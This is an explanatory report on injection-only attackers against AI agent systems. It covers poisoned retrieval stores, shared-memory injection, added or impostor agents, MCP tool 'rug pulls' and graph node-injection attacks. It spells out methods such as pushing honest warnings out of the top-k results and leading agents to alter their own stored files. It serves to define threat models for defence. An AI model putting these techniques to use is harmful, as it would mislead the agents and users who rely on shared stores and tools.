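# Injection-only attackers in networks of AI agents and shared knowledge stores

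## How AI agents depend on things that outsiders can add

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as searching a database or placing an order, and may exchange messages with other agents. It gets much of what it needs for a task from documents, other agents' answers and the tools themselves, and in many systems strangers can contribute all of these. An injection-only attacker can add new items but has no control over existing ones. How much such an attacker can do depends on how agents find and use what others supply.

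On its own, a language model only produces text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that surrounds the model in an agent. One component turns the model's text into actions, another feeds observations back, and others give access to tools and keep a memory of earlier events. The agent plans a step, acts, reads the result and plans again. An ordinary automated workflow follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance, whereas an agent picks its next step based on what it has just read.

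Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, write this as a function:

(actions, reply) = agent(context, arrivals)

The context is what the agent has accumulated so far. The arrivals are new items, such as a user's request, a tool result or texts from a database. The actions are tool calls and messages to other agents, and the system adds them to the context before the next round. An item that arrives early can therefore influence much later steps through the actions and replies it led to.

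In an invented example, a chain of veterinary clinics runs a purchasing assistant, and a clinic manager asks it to buy a vaccine refrigerator that holds between 2 and 8 °C, costs less than €3,000 and arrives within two weeks. The chain is the assistant's principal, meaning the organisation it acts for. The assistant searches a store of texts that it shares with the purchasing agents of other clinic chains, asks several agents for a recommendation, and picks a tool to place the order. The scenario is plausible, since *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) mentions existing tools that let agents search Amazon's marketplace and make payments in cryptocurrency.

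### Retrieval from a shared store

The assistant's model was trained on texts written before some date, so it has no information about a refrigerator released last month. It may also have little information about veterinary equipment, and it may generate false statements when it lacks information. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches texts relevant to a question and gives them to the model before it answers. The texts come from a knowledge store, a collection that one or more agents search for information.

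Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out the procedure. A program called an encoder turns each text in the store into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar matters get similar vectors. When a question comes in, an encoder turns it into a vector as well. The system then computes a score for every text T against the question Q:

score(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T))

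Here f is the encoder for questions, g is the encoder for texts (the two may be the same), and Sim is a measure of similarity, such as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The system fetches the k texts with the highest scores (the top-k) and gives them to the model with the question, and the model uses them to write its answer.

Real vectors are long, but this example uses only two numbers per vector. Suppose the assistant's question about vaccine refrigerators has the vector (0.8, 0.6). The store holds a data sheet for refrigerator A at (0.6, 0.8), a review of refrigerator B at (1, 0) and an article on vaccine transport at (0, 1). All these vectors have length 1, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and the scores are 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60. If k is 2, the model receives the data sheet and the review. Now somebody adds a text about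 refrigerator C at (0.96, 0.28). Its score is about 0.94, so it replaces the review of refrigerator B in the top-k. The model no longer receives the review, although it remains unchanged in the store.

This follows because the model reads a fixed number of texts, k, which is small compared with the store. One of the collections that Zou and colleagues used holds 2,681,468 texts, so with k at five, a model would read about two texts in every million. The answer depends almost entirely on which few texts rank highest.

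An outsider can add a document to the knowledge store at this point. Zou and colleagues list Wikipedia, news articles and financial documents among the usual sources for these stores, and outsiders write all of them. In the example, manufacturers submit data sheets, customers post reviews, and a crawler collects web pages.

### Memory that agents write themselves

An agent's memory works much the same way, except that the agent writes the entries itself. Ji and colleagues describe this memory as essentially a specialised retrieval database that supplies historical context. After the purchase, the assistant might record that the supplier delivered in nine days and that the door seal was faulty, then fetch that note next month when a similar request comes in.

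When agents share a memory, each reads what the others wrote. Anthropic's *Agents you can coach* (2026) describes how the software company Asana runs agents with separate roles and a shared memory. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports on a team of 1,000 agents that used general tools and a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A team of that size could hardly work without a common record.

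Shared memory can carry an outsider's claim to agents that did not run the search that first fetched it. If the purchasing assistant reads on a manufacturer's product page that refrigerator C needs no servicing, it may save the claim to shared memory in its own words. Another clinic's agent may later fetch that note and, unless the system records where each entry came from, see no sign that the claim came from the manufacturer.

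### Consulting other agents

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that exchange messages while they work. Ji and colleagues distinguish broadcast communication from peer-to-peer communication, in which one agent writes directly to another.

Reid and colleagues describe the common ways to divide work among agents. An orchestrator may split a task among specialists. The purchasing assistant, for example, could give one agent the technical comparison and another the delivery terms, then combine their answers. In a swarm, no agent is in charge, and all of them discuss the same problem. In looser networks, each agent has a standing job, such as finance or logistics, and when it needs help it has to find agents it did not know before.

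Agents tend to accept each other's output without checking it, however they are arranged. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example that involves no attacker. A manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K, and the procurement agent accepts the figure, calculates materials for 105,000 units and places rush orders at a premium.

Reid and colleagues also assume that a single organisation controls all the agents. That assumption doesn't hold for the purchasing assistant, which consults agents belonging to other clinic chains and to suppliers. Products that combine agents with different principals are already on the market. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, point to a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents add to one group cart, and to Slack channels where agents from different companies work alongside a team. They also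 tested four such settings with simulated users, and in all four the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives a possible reason, which is that agents work well with other agents they can treat like tools, sending a clear request and getting a clear answer, but struggle with long-lived peers that have goals of their own.

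When the agents disagree about the best refrigerator, the system needs a way to choose one. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compares the two standard methods. In a majority vote, each of N agents answers separately and the most frequent answer wins. In a debate, each agent first answers alone, then reads the answers of the agents it can observe and revises its own. After a set number of rounds, the system usually takes a majority vote on the final answers.

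The comparison used five agents, seven benchmarks and two small open models. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% correct, the best of nine debate set-ups 73.8% and a plain majority vote 76.9%. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for most of the gain. For Qwen, however, the vote's lead comes from two mathematics tests, and on each of the other five at least one form of debate scored slightly higher. A vote takes less computation than a debate, and in these tests it did about as well or better.

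There is a mathematical reason to like votes. Suppose there are K possible answers, the correct one is the most likely for every agent, and it leads the runner-up by a margin Δ. Choi and colleagues prove that, once N exceeds K/Δ²,

P(the vote is correct) ≥ 1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²)

With four refrigerators to choose from and a margin of 0.2, the formula applies only above 100 agents, and at 1,000 agents it guarantees a correct vote more than 99% of the time. A separate, sharper bound covers small groups. The proof requires that the agents answer independently and start from the same beliefs. Many agents with one owner and one purpose would not meet that requirement, and simply counting answers cannot detect the problem.

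In a debate, an agent's belief also depends on answers that others contribute. Choi and colleagues model this belief as a weight for each possible answer, and every answer the agent observes adds 1 to that answer's weight. Say the purchasing assistant gives refrigerator A a weight of 3 and refrigerator B a weight of 2, so its belief in A is 3/5, or 60%. It then observes five answers, including its own, with one for A and four for B. The weights become 4 and 6, and its belief in A falls to 40%. All five answers count equally, whoever gave them. Real language models need not follow this rule exactly, but it shows how an agent behaves if it cannot tell good advisers from bad ones.

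An outsider can add an agent to the discussion, to the vote, or to the suppliers that answer the assistant's enquiries.

### Choosing a tool

Once the assistant has chosen a refrigerator, it places the order through a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that is currently the dominant one for agent tools, according to Stein. In July, the project behind the standard reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

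The Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) describes how an agent learns that a tool exists. The client, which is the software that connects the model to servers, requests a list of tools from each server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which defines the tool's inputs and their format. In the specification's example, the tool has the name "get_weather", the description "Get current weather information for a location" and one required input, the location. The model reads the list and selects a tool, the client sends the call to the server, and the server returns a result that the model reads.

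The specification calls this design "model-controlled". It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. If three servers offer tools for ordering refrigerators, the model chooses between them using names, descriptions and schemas written by the suppliers. The list does not contain the tools' code. Tool names should be unique within one server, but they are of limited help in comparing servers, because two servers may offer tools with the same name and may even share a server name. A server may also change its list over time. Some tools carry annotations, for example on whether the tool can delete data, and the specification requires clients to treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

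An outsider can add a tool at this point by publishing a server, which any developer, research group or organisation can do (*From Docs to Descriptions*, 2026). According to the Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the official catalogue checks that a publisher controls the GitHub account or internet domain in the server's name. It leaves code scanning to the sites that host the code and the marketplaces that copy the catalogue's entries, although its maintainers can remove malicious servers by hand. A new server reaches the purchasing assistant once someone connects it or the assistant's software looks for servers in a marketplace.

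### Why these places are open

The clinic chain could shut outsiders out by limiting the assistant to documents that its staff wrote, agents that it runs and a handful of approved tools. But this would make the assistant much less useful.

AI agents depend on outside contributions partly because no single organisation can write every data sheet or build every tool. Stein collected 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Their publishers included agent developers, service companies, a bank and open-source programmers. Outsiders are also often quicker. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, while Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its assistant in April 2025 and OpenAI followed in August.

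Freshness matters for similar reasons, since prices, stock and products change faster than any reviewer can follow. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 16,548 servers in the official catalogue on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August, an increase of about 195 a day. In a random sample of 400 servers of the kind that users install on their own machines, 37.5% never started. Two thirds of 24 hand-picked servers completed the first exchange with a client, compared with just under half of the random sample. Selection does improve quality, but selecting from about 195 additions a day takes a great deal of work. The servers that ran offered a median of eight tools each, so there are also far more descriptions to check than servers.

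Suppliers want to be listed where agents can find them. One aim of the catalogue, when the project launched it in 2025, was to expand the reach of servers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The project's July post quotes an executive at the software company Honeycomb, who said that agents now make nearly 20% of the monthly interactive queries there. A firm that agents cannot find loses that kind of business, and a buyer whose assistant knows only the established firms may pay more for a refrigerator. Marketplaces also have an interest in long lists. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports 45,340 servers on Baidu's MCP World and 30,136 on MCP Market, both more than Afsar found in the official catalogue.

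Meanwhile, adding things has become easier, and a bad choice can do more harm. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new MCP servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. Over the 16 months of the study, tools that change something in the world, such as by editing files or sending money, rose from 27% to 65% of all use, as estimated from downloads. The purchasing assistant is in this group, so if it picks the wrong tool, the clinic may have paid before anyone looks at the order.

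## What an injection-only attacker may and may not do

When a supplier submits a data sheet to the clinics' shared store, registers an agent or publishes a tool server, the system grows and everything already in it stays the same. Zou and colleagues write this as a union of two sets. They call the original knowledge store D and the attacker's texts Γ (a capital gamma). After the attack, the assistant searches

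D ∪ Γ

which contains every text in D, word for word, plus every text in Γ. In their version, the attacker picks M questions, decides on a wanted answer to each and adds N texts per question, so Γ holds M × N texts. The attacker tries to maximise the attack success rate, which is the share of the M questions that get the wanted answer.

The notation extends easily to agents and tools. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent system as ⟨A, K, T, E⟩, meaning a set of agents, a shared knowledge base, a set of tools and the environment in which they run. An injection-only attacker can turn this into

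⟨A ∪ A⁺, K ∪ K⁺, T ∪ T⁺, E⟩

where the plus signs mark the attacker's additions, any of which may be empty.

Some systems also store links, such as which account follows which. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, define the attacker for such graphs. Let L be a table with a 1 wherever two existing nodes have a link and a 0 elsewhere. After the attack, the table becomes

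L′ = [L, B; Bᵀ, C]

where the semicolon starts a new row, B holds the links between old and new nodes, Bᵀ is B with rows and columns swapped, and C holds the links among the new nodes. The attacker fills in B and C but cannot touch L. If a graph has 1,000 nodes and the attacker adds 10, there are 10,000 possible links between old and new nodes, while the 499,500 pairs of old nodes stay as they were. An existing node keeps its own data and its old links, but it may gain a neighbour, and a model that judges nodes by their neighbours may then judge it differently.

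### What a full threat model has to fix

A threat model specifies who might attack a system and why, what they can do, and which guarantees the system should still provide. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) argues that threat models for networks of agents also need to cover details such as the attacker's position in the network, how far its influence spreads and whether it can reach shared memory. Saying only that an attacker "can add but not alter" therefore leaves much of the threat model unspecified.

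There is no agreed limit on how much the attacker may add, and papers measure this budget in different ways. Zou and colleagues count the texts that go into the store. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) counts only the malicious texts that reach the top-k, and calls that number k′. If an attacker adds 1,000 texts and only one ranks high enough for the model to read it, the budget is 1,000 by the first measure and 1 by the second. Chen and colleagues limit the number of new nodes and give each one between 1 and b links. They also keep the new nodes' features within the range found in the original graph, which rules out extremely large values.

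The number of identities an attacker controls matters separately from the texts it injects. A rule that allows each account one review blocks all but one of fifty reviews from a single account, but none of the same fifty reviews if they come from fifty accounts. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recommend assuming the worst case, in which a single adversary controls all the malicious participants. Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, assume instead that malicious agents cannot collude. Results under that assumption may not carry over to a supplier who runs ten agents together.

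Papers differ even more in what they assume the attacker knows. Zou and colleagues' attacker never sees the texts in the store, and has the parameters of the retriever (the program that finds relevant texts) in one setting but not in another. The attacker in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* does not know which model screens its inputs and does not adapt to it. Xiang and colleagues assume the attacker knows everything, including the defence, the store and the users' questions. An attack is more worrying if it needs little knowledge, and a defence is more reassuring if it holds against an attacker with full knowledge, so researchers have good reasons to make different assumptions when studying attacks and defences.

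Attackers differ in whether they can query the system. Zou and colleagues' attacker cannot query the language model, so it has to add its texts without trying them out. The attacker in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) can only ask questions and read the answers.

Finally, attackers differ in how much they control what their additions connect to. Chen and colleagues let the attacker choose which existing nodes its new nodes link to. That suits a network where anyone can follow anyone, but overstates the attacker's control where the other side has to accept. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li et al. (2026) study skills, which are packages that extend what an agent can do. Their attacker cannot force anyone to install a skill and depends on the user or the agent selecting it. Similarly, a new agent in a supplier directory has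 no influence on the purchasing assistant until the assistant consults it. For documents, the ranking determines what is selected, usually without a person looking.

### Neighbouring kinds of attacker

A modification attacker can alter items already in the system, for instance by changing the temperature range in a competitor's data sheet. In the graph notation, this attacker changes entries of L or the features of existing nodes.

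An attacker who takes over an existing agent gains more than one who adds a new agent, because the existing agent has a record with its partners, a memory and perhaps permission to spend money. Laws and colleagues class both kinds of agent as malicious, because once inside, both can send any message and ignore or delay tasks, but neither can forge or alter other agents' messages. In the systems they study, however, each agent does part of a task and forwards the rest with the user's original request and a list of the work done so far. An added agent that receives such a message can forward a different request, and later agents never see the sender's intact copy. An attacker who only added an agent can therefore alter information in transit unless later agents can check it against the original.

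"Insider" describes a person's position, so an insider can be either an injection attacker or a modification attacker. Zou and colleagues count an employee who adds misleading texts to a company's private store as an injection attacker. An employee who rewrites other people's texts is a modification attacker.

A Byzantine agent may behave in any way, and the term doesn't specify how the agent joined. Classical results about Byzantine participants assume a fixed membership. According to the best known of these results, participants who cannot sign their messages are guaranteed to reach agreement only if fewer than a third of them are Byzantine. Ten honest participants can therefore tolerate four Byzantine ones (4 out of 14) but not five (5 out of 15). An injection-only attacker can keep adding agents until it has five, so the guarantee offers little protection without a separate limit on who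 may join.

Training-data poisoning changes what a model learns, and it may also work by adding texts. If the clinics delete a poisoned document from their store, the assistant can no longer retrieve it, but a model that has trained on the document keeps whatever it learned. Research on graphs does not always separate the two kinds of attack. Chen and colleagues' attacker acts only after training, but Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Resisting Graph Adversarial Attack via Cooperative Homophilous Augmentation*, study fake nodes in the graph on which the model trains.

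A text is a prompt injection if it gives the model instructions that its user never intended, whereas "injection-only" describes the attacker's access. A new product page with hidden instructions for purchasing assistants is both. A new product page with a false temperature range and no instructions is an injection-only attack without prompt injection, as are most of Zou and colleagues' poisoned documents. Hidden instructions that somebody inserts into an existing page are prompt injection by a modification attacker. The distinction matters for defence because a filter that looks for instructions will not catch a false data sheet.

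### Hard cases

Zou and colleagues treat malicious edits to Wikipedia as a way of injecting texts, and cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of its documents. Replacing a sentence is always a modification, but whether adding a paragraph to an existing page counts as an addition depends on what the store treats as one item. If each paragraph has its own vector, the new paragraph is a new item and the others stay the same. If the store keeps whole pages, the page's text and vector both change, so the edit is a modification. Many stores cut pages into pieces of fixed length, so a new paragraph near the top shifts the boundaries of every piece below it. A threat model should therefore specify what counts as one item.

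*Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the "rug pull", in which a tool server first offers a harmless service, wins its users' trust and later changes the tool's description or behaviour. The Model Context Protocol does not forbid such changes. Some common ways of starting a server fetch a fresh copy each time, so a user may run the new version without deciding to update. The attacker alters an existing item in this case, but one that it supplied itself.

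A strict definition would exclude the rug pull, since the tool was already in the system when it changed. A looser one lets attackers alter their own additions but not what others supplied. The looser definition fits tool servers better, because suppliers normally keep control of what they publish. However, a check at approval is enough only against the strict attacker, because the looser one can change the tool afterward. A system can restore the strict case by recording exactly which version it approved and treating every update as a new tool. Li et al. also consider an attacker who steals a publisher's credentials and so reaches everyone who installed the publisher's skill. That is modification under either definition, because the skill belonged to somebody else.

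A new process may also answer in an existing agent's place. According to Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, current frameworks identify an agent by its position in the workflow, so whatever responds at that position counts as the agent. They propose that a process p should count as agent a only if it passes a cryptographic check:

identity(p) = a if and only if verify(p, a) = 1

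The researchers examined 147 recorded runs of agent systems, none of which involved an attacker, and found the conditions for such a substitution in 77. In 45 runs, agents repeated a failed tool call without checking that the same endpoint answered the second time. The recordings show that an opening exists, but they don't show how easily an outsider could reach it. In a separate simulation with ten agents, the researchers put the impostor in place themselves, and the other agents accepted and forwarded its output in 76% to 78% of runs, depending on the model.

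Substituting a new agent for an existing one counts as modification. Although nobody rewrites the original agent, the substitution in effect changes the system's rule about which agent answers at each position. An agent that joins under a new name, even a confusingly similar one, is still an addition.

The remaining case concerns a user whose ordinary questions end up in shared memory. In Dong and colleagues' study, the attacker has the same access as any other user and cannot write to the memory directly. The agent stores its past interactions and reuses them for other people, so the attacker's questions and the agent's own reasoning become new entries. On average, 98.2% of the attempts to plant an entry succeeded, as did 76.8% of the later attacks on other users. *MemPoison* (2026) describes workplace assistants that condense a shared conversation into a common memory, to which every participant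 can contribute in this way. Both cases fit the definition because the agent adds new entries with content supplied by the attacker, and the old entries remain.

The same thing can happen without an attacker. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, give the example of a user who tells a hospital's database agent that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this and later applies it to a colleague who meant the calendar year. The researchers wrote a set of such harmless conventions and paired each with up to three later tasks that the agent, running on GPT-4o, had solved without it. With the convention in shared memory, 57% to 71% of the later runs went wrong, depending on the dataset. The researchers chose conventions that could mislead, so the figures do not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

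It seems better to leave intent out of the definition, because the memory receives the same kind of entry whether or not the user meant harm, and the next user gets the same wrong answer. Yang and colleagues also tested a program that removes personal conventions from each interaction before storing it. Without any judgement about motives, it cut the error rate from 57% to 6% on a set of workplace chats and from 71% to 33% on one of the hospital databases. Intent matters more for defences that punish, since a fine or a ban will not deter someone who meant no harm.

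"Cannot alter existing items" has to mean that the attacker cannot alter them directly, because an agent may be led to alter them instead. An agent that can write to its memory can often overwrite it too. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), the attacker can only place content where the agent will read it, but an agent deceived by that content may then use its own permissions to change its stored files. At the operating-system level, these changes come from the same agent as legitimate ones and go to the same files. The changes an attacker can cause indirectly therefore depend on what the agents may alter.

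### How adding can work as deletion

An added text can push an existing one out of the top-k even if no agent overwrites anything. Earlier, the text about refrigerator C pushed out the review of refrigerator B in this way. Now suppose that k is 5 and the manufacturer of refrigerator C adds two texts to the store. The scores in this example are invented.

| Rank | Before | Score | After | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
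| 1 | Data sheet for refrigerator A | 0.92 | Data sheet for refrigerator A | 0.92 |
| 2 | Comparative test | 0.90 | Comparative test | 0.90 |
| 3 | Buying guide | 0.87 | Buying guide | 0.87 |
| 4 | Hospital report that C froze its vaccines | 0.83 | First added text | 0.85 |
| 5 | Engineer's note on the same fault | 0.80 | Second added text | 0.84 |

The hospital report now ranks sixth and the engineer's note seventh, so the assistant reads neither. The added texts need not deny the fault. Two accurate but bland descriptions of refrigerator C would be enough if both scored above 0.83, and a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with them. Adding texts is better for the manufacturer than deleting the two warnings, because its own texts take their places instead of the next two honest ones.

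The number of additions needed follows from the ranking. To push out the honest text at rank r, an attacker needs

k − r + 1

texts that score higher than it does. With k = 5, that means one text to remove the fifth-ranked text, two to remove the fourth and five to remove the first. An injection-only attacker thus has to start from the bottom of the list, while a modification attacker can go straight for the best text. Xiang and colleagues accordingly treat a modification as the removal of any text the attacker likes, followed by an injection. On one multiple-choice test with ten retrieved texts, their defence guaranteed a correct answer to 71% of questions against one injected text and to 59% against one modified text. In graphs the comparison can go the other way, since Chen and colleagues prove for a simplified model that added nodes can do at least as much harm as alterations on no larger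 a budget.

Displacement is weaker than deletion in some respects. The hospital report is still in the store, so a question about freezing faults in refrigerator C might well find it, and removing the two added texts restores the old ranking. Raising k to 10 makes displacement harder, because pushing out the fourth-ranked text then takes seven additions instead of two, but the assistant has twice as much to read on every question. Displacement can't happen in a system that reads every text above a fixed score, but an attacker could flood that system with more text than the model can handle.

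The same arithmetic applies wherever an agent works from a short list, such as when the assistant asks only the three best-rated suppliers or compares the first ten tools in a marketplace. A vote has no fixed number of places, so injected votes don't displace honest ones, but they do reduce each honest vote's share of the total.

### Is this the realistic attacker?

Studies of injection attacks often justify their choice of attacker as realistic. They argue that real attackers will mostly add data, because anyone can do that, while few people have the access needed to alter existing data. Zhu and colleagues argue that creating fake users is easier than manipulating a recommender system's genuine data, and that fake accounts are also harder to detect. Chen and colleagues write that altering the original graph is prohibitively expensive in many real settings. Both claims are plausible, but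 neither paper measures what attackers pay or do.

There is some direct evidence that adding is easy. Song and colleagues submitted a test server to three marketplaces for MCP tools, Smithery.ai, MCP.so and Glama, and all three accepted it. For ethical reasons, they made the server harmless and disclosed this in its documentation, so even a careful reviewer might have accepted it. The test shows that a newcomer can list a server on these marketplaces with little difficulty, but it is weaker evidence of how they would treat a server that did real damage.

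An attacker who can get into a marketplace may still be unable to get into a particular system. The clinics' store is open to suppliers, but a law firm's private archive may accept texts only from its staff. Dong and colleagues assume that all users share one memory. For systems that keep users' memories apart, they suggest that an attacker could hijack an account, but an injection-only attacker is supposed not to need that kind of access. *MemPoison* offers another route, since an assistant with a separate memory for each user may still read web pages, shared documents and emails from outside. "Anyone can add" therefore holds for open marketplaces and for stores that collect texts from the web, but it holds for a closed system only as far as its agents read outside material.

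The claim that an attacker can't alter anything without access has more exceptions. Anyone can edit most wiki pages. A tool supplier already has access to its own tool and can change it after approval. A misled agent may alter files for the attacker, and where frameworks don't check identities, an impostor can answer as another agent without credentials. The claim holds best where each contributor to a store has separate write permissions, tool versions are fixed and agents can't overwrite what is stored, but few of these safeguards come by default.

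How realistic this attacker is therefore depends on the system, and an operator who prepares only for added documents may still be vulnerable to an intruder with a stolen password. But the injection-only attacker is worth studying however common it is, because an intruder who can both add and alter documents has all the same options. If a defence fails against a few added documents, it will also fail against that intruder.

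## Why adding nodes to a graph can do more harm than altering it

One of the few mathematical comparisons between adding items and altering them comes from research on graph neural networks. A graph neural network predicts a label for each node of a graph, such as the research field of each paper in a citation network. It uses the node's features, which are numbers that describe it, and the features of the nodes it links to. The neighbours' features help because linked nodes tend to resemble each other, which is called homophily. For example, a paper that mostly cites medical papers is probably a medical paper.

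The network works in rounds. In slightly simplified notation from Chen and colleagues, round k computes for every node u

h_u(k) = σ(W_k · agg{h_v(k−1) : v is u or a neighbour of u})

At the start, h_u(0) is the node's list of features. In each round, "agg" combines the node's numbers with those of its neighbours, usually as a mean or a sum. W_k is a table of weights that the network learned in training, and σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last round's result gives the label. After two rounds, a node's label also depends on its neighbours' neighbours, and each additional round extends this reach by one link.

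Suppose a marketplace uses such a network to label suppliers as reliable or suspect. In a simplified version, each supplier has one feature between −1 and 1, and the network scores a supplier by averaging its feature with those of its trading partners in a single round. A score above zero means "reliable". Supplier U has a feature of 0.3 and trades with two suppliers at 0.2 and 0.1, so its score is (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1)/3 = 0.2. Anyone who can give U a new neighbour can change this score without altering U's own data.

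### Two attacks and their budgets

A graph injection attack extends the table of links from L to L′, as described earlier. It extends the table of features X in the same way, to

X′ = [X; X⁺]

where X⁺ holds the features of the new nodes. Let s be the largest number of nodes that the attacker may add under the limits already mentioned, with b again the most links per node.

A graph modification attacker may make at most s changes to L and X in total, and may not change any feature by more than a small amount ε.

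The injection attacker's budget counts whole nodes, each with up to b links and freely chosen features, while the modification attacker's budget counts single changes to links or features.

### From NIPA to a comparison

Early attacks on graph neural networks altered existing links and features. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning*, argued that attackers rarely control the existing nodes, and studied adding new ones instead. Their method, NIPA, added fake nodes with fake labels before the network was trained. It chose the labels and links using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. It kept the fake nodes' features close to the average of the real nodes' features.

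On Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 papers, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 79.0% when the attacker added 1% more nodes, and to 69.8% with 10% more. The same numbers of fake nodes with random links and labels lowered it to 84.0% and 75.6%. Choosing links and labels carefully therefore increased the drop in accuracy by a larger factor when the attacker added fewer nodes.

The KDD Cup 2020, a data-mining competition, set node injection as a task. Competitors could add up to 500 nodes, with at most 100 links each, to a citation network of 659,574 nodes. They could not see the defending models, which had already finished training. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) later tested their own attack, TDGIA, against the competition's 12 best defences. TDGIA lowered the defences' weighted average accuracy by 8.1 percentage points, from 68.6% to 60.5%, compared with 3.7 points for the strongest submitted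 attack.

The 500 added nodes made up less than 0.1% of the graph, but with 100 links each, they could have linked to each of the 50,000 target nodes once. Choosing carefully which existing nodes to link to almost doubled the damage.

Both papers chose injection because it seemed easier for an outsider. Chen and colleagues asked in 2022 whether it was also more powerful.

### What Theorem 1 states

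Their Theorem 1 concerns a linearised network, which leaves out the function σ. All k rounds then reduce to one product:

H = L̂ᵏXΘ

Here L̂ is the table of links after two adjustments: every node gets a link to itself, and links count for less when the nodes at their ends have many of them. Θ combines the learned weights. The attacker tries to make a quantity called the attack loss as low as possible, and a lower value means worse predictions. For every modification budget, the theorem states, there is an injection budget no larger than it for which

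attack loss(best injection) ≤ attack loss(best modification)

The theorem assumes a fixed network with no defence, and two attackers who each find their best possible attack. Both budgets must be small compared with the graph, and every node must have at least one link. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that injection does at least as much harm as altering the graph, and strictly more only in some cases.

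### Why it holds

The proof shows that an added node can imitate an alteration. Suppose a modification attacker wants the marketplace to label supplier U as suspect, and links U to an existing supplier V whose feature is −0.8. U's score becomes (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.8)/4 = −0.05, and its label changes.

An injection attacker can't link U to V, because both already exist. But it can register a new supplier W, link W to both U and V, and give it the feature −0.8. U again has three neighbours, and its score is again −0.05. V's score may differ between the two attacks, but the attacker only cares about U.

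In the theorem's network the copy needs a correction, because links count for less at nodes with many of them. For one round, Chen and colleagues find that W's feature must be

x_W = √3/√(d + 1) · x_V

where d is the number of V's links, including the one to itself. The 3 is the same count for W, which links to U, V and itself. If V has one neighbour, d is 2 and W copies V's feature exactly. If V has 11 neighbours, W needs only 48% of it. An isolated V would require 122%, which could fall outside the permitted range, and this is why the theorem excludes isolated nodes. With more rounds, W also passes on what it receives from U and V. Chen and colleagues work out the case of two rounds and then prove by induction that a suitable feature exists for any number.

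So far the two attackers can do equal harm. The injection attacker has an advantage because W's feature can take any value in the range, while V's is almost fixed. The attacker can choose a value that does more harm than the copied one, if such a value exists, and otherwise use the copy.

Injected nodes can imitate an added link more easily than a removed one. A new neighbour with the opposite feature can cancel an old one in the sum. If U loses its neighbour at 0.2, its score is 0.4/2 = 0.2. If U keeps that neighbour and gains one at −0.2, its score is 0.4/4 = 0.1. The label is the same in both cases, but the scores differ. Chen and colleagues only sketch the proof for removed links. They concentrate on added links, where the theorem is best supported, because earlier work found that these do the most harm.

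The comparison also depends on counting one new node as equal to one changed link. If registering a convincing supplier costs ten times as much as creating a link, an attacker with a fixed budget may do better by creating links. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) argues that altering a graph requires permission and can easily set off alarms, which would make alterations more expensive. That is plausible for an outsider, but the theorem does not account for either cost.

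Chen and colleagues extend the result to ordinary, non-linear networks only on average, and only by assuming that every path through the network is equally likely to be active. In their experiments on undefended networks, injection consistently did more damage than modification. They also warn that methods developed on linearised networks adapt poorly to more complex models, especially Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

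### Graphs whose nodes carry text

Some graphs are closer to what AI agents read because each node carries a text, such as a paper's abstract or a product description. In *GRAPHTEXTACK*, Ma, Trivedi and Koutra (2026) attacked graph neural networks that use a language model to turn these texts into features. Their attacker added nodes before training and could query the target model but not look inside it. The researchers also ran attacks that altered existing texts or links. The table gives the accuracy that remained after the attacks for one of the two types of network they tested.

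| Dataset | No attack | Existing texts altered | Existing links altered (5% budget) | Nodes added (5% budget) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0% | 74.4% | 74.8% | 62.0% |
| PubMed | 71.7% | 71.8% | 65.0% | 42.1% |
| WikiCS | 76.3% | 74.3% | 67.4% | 61.4% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 75.4% | 72.1% | 72.4% | 66.6% |
| ogbn-products | 83.5% | 75.5% | 77.9% | 69.1% |

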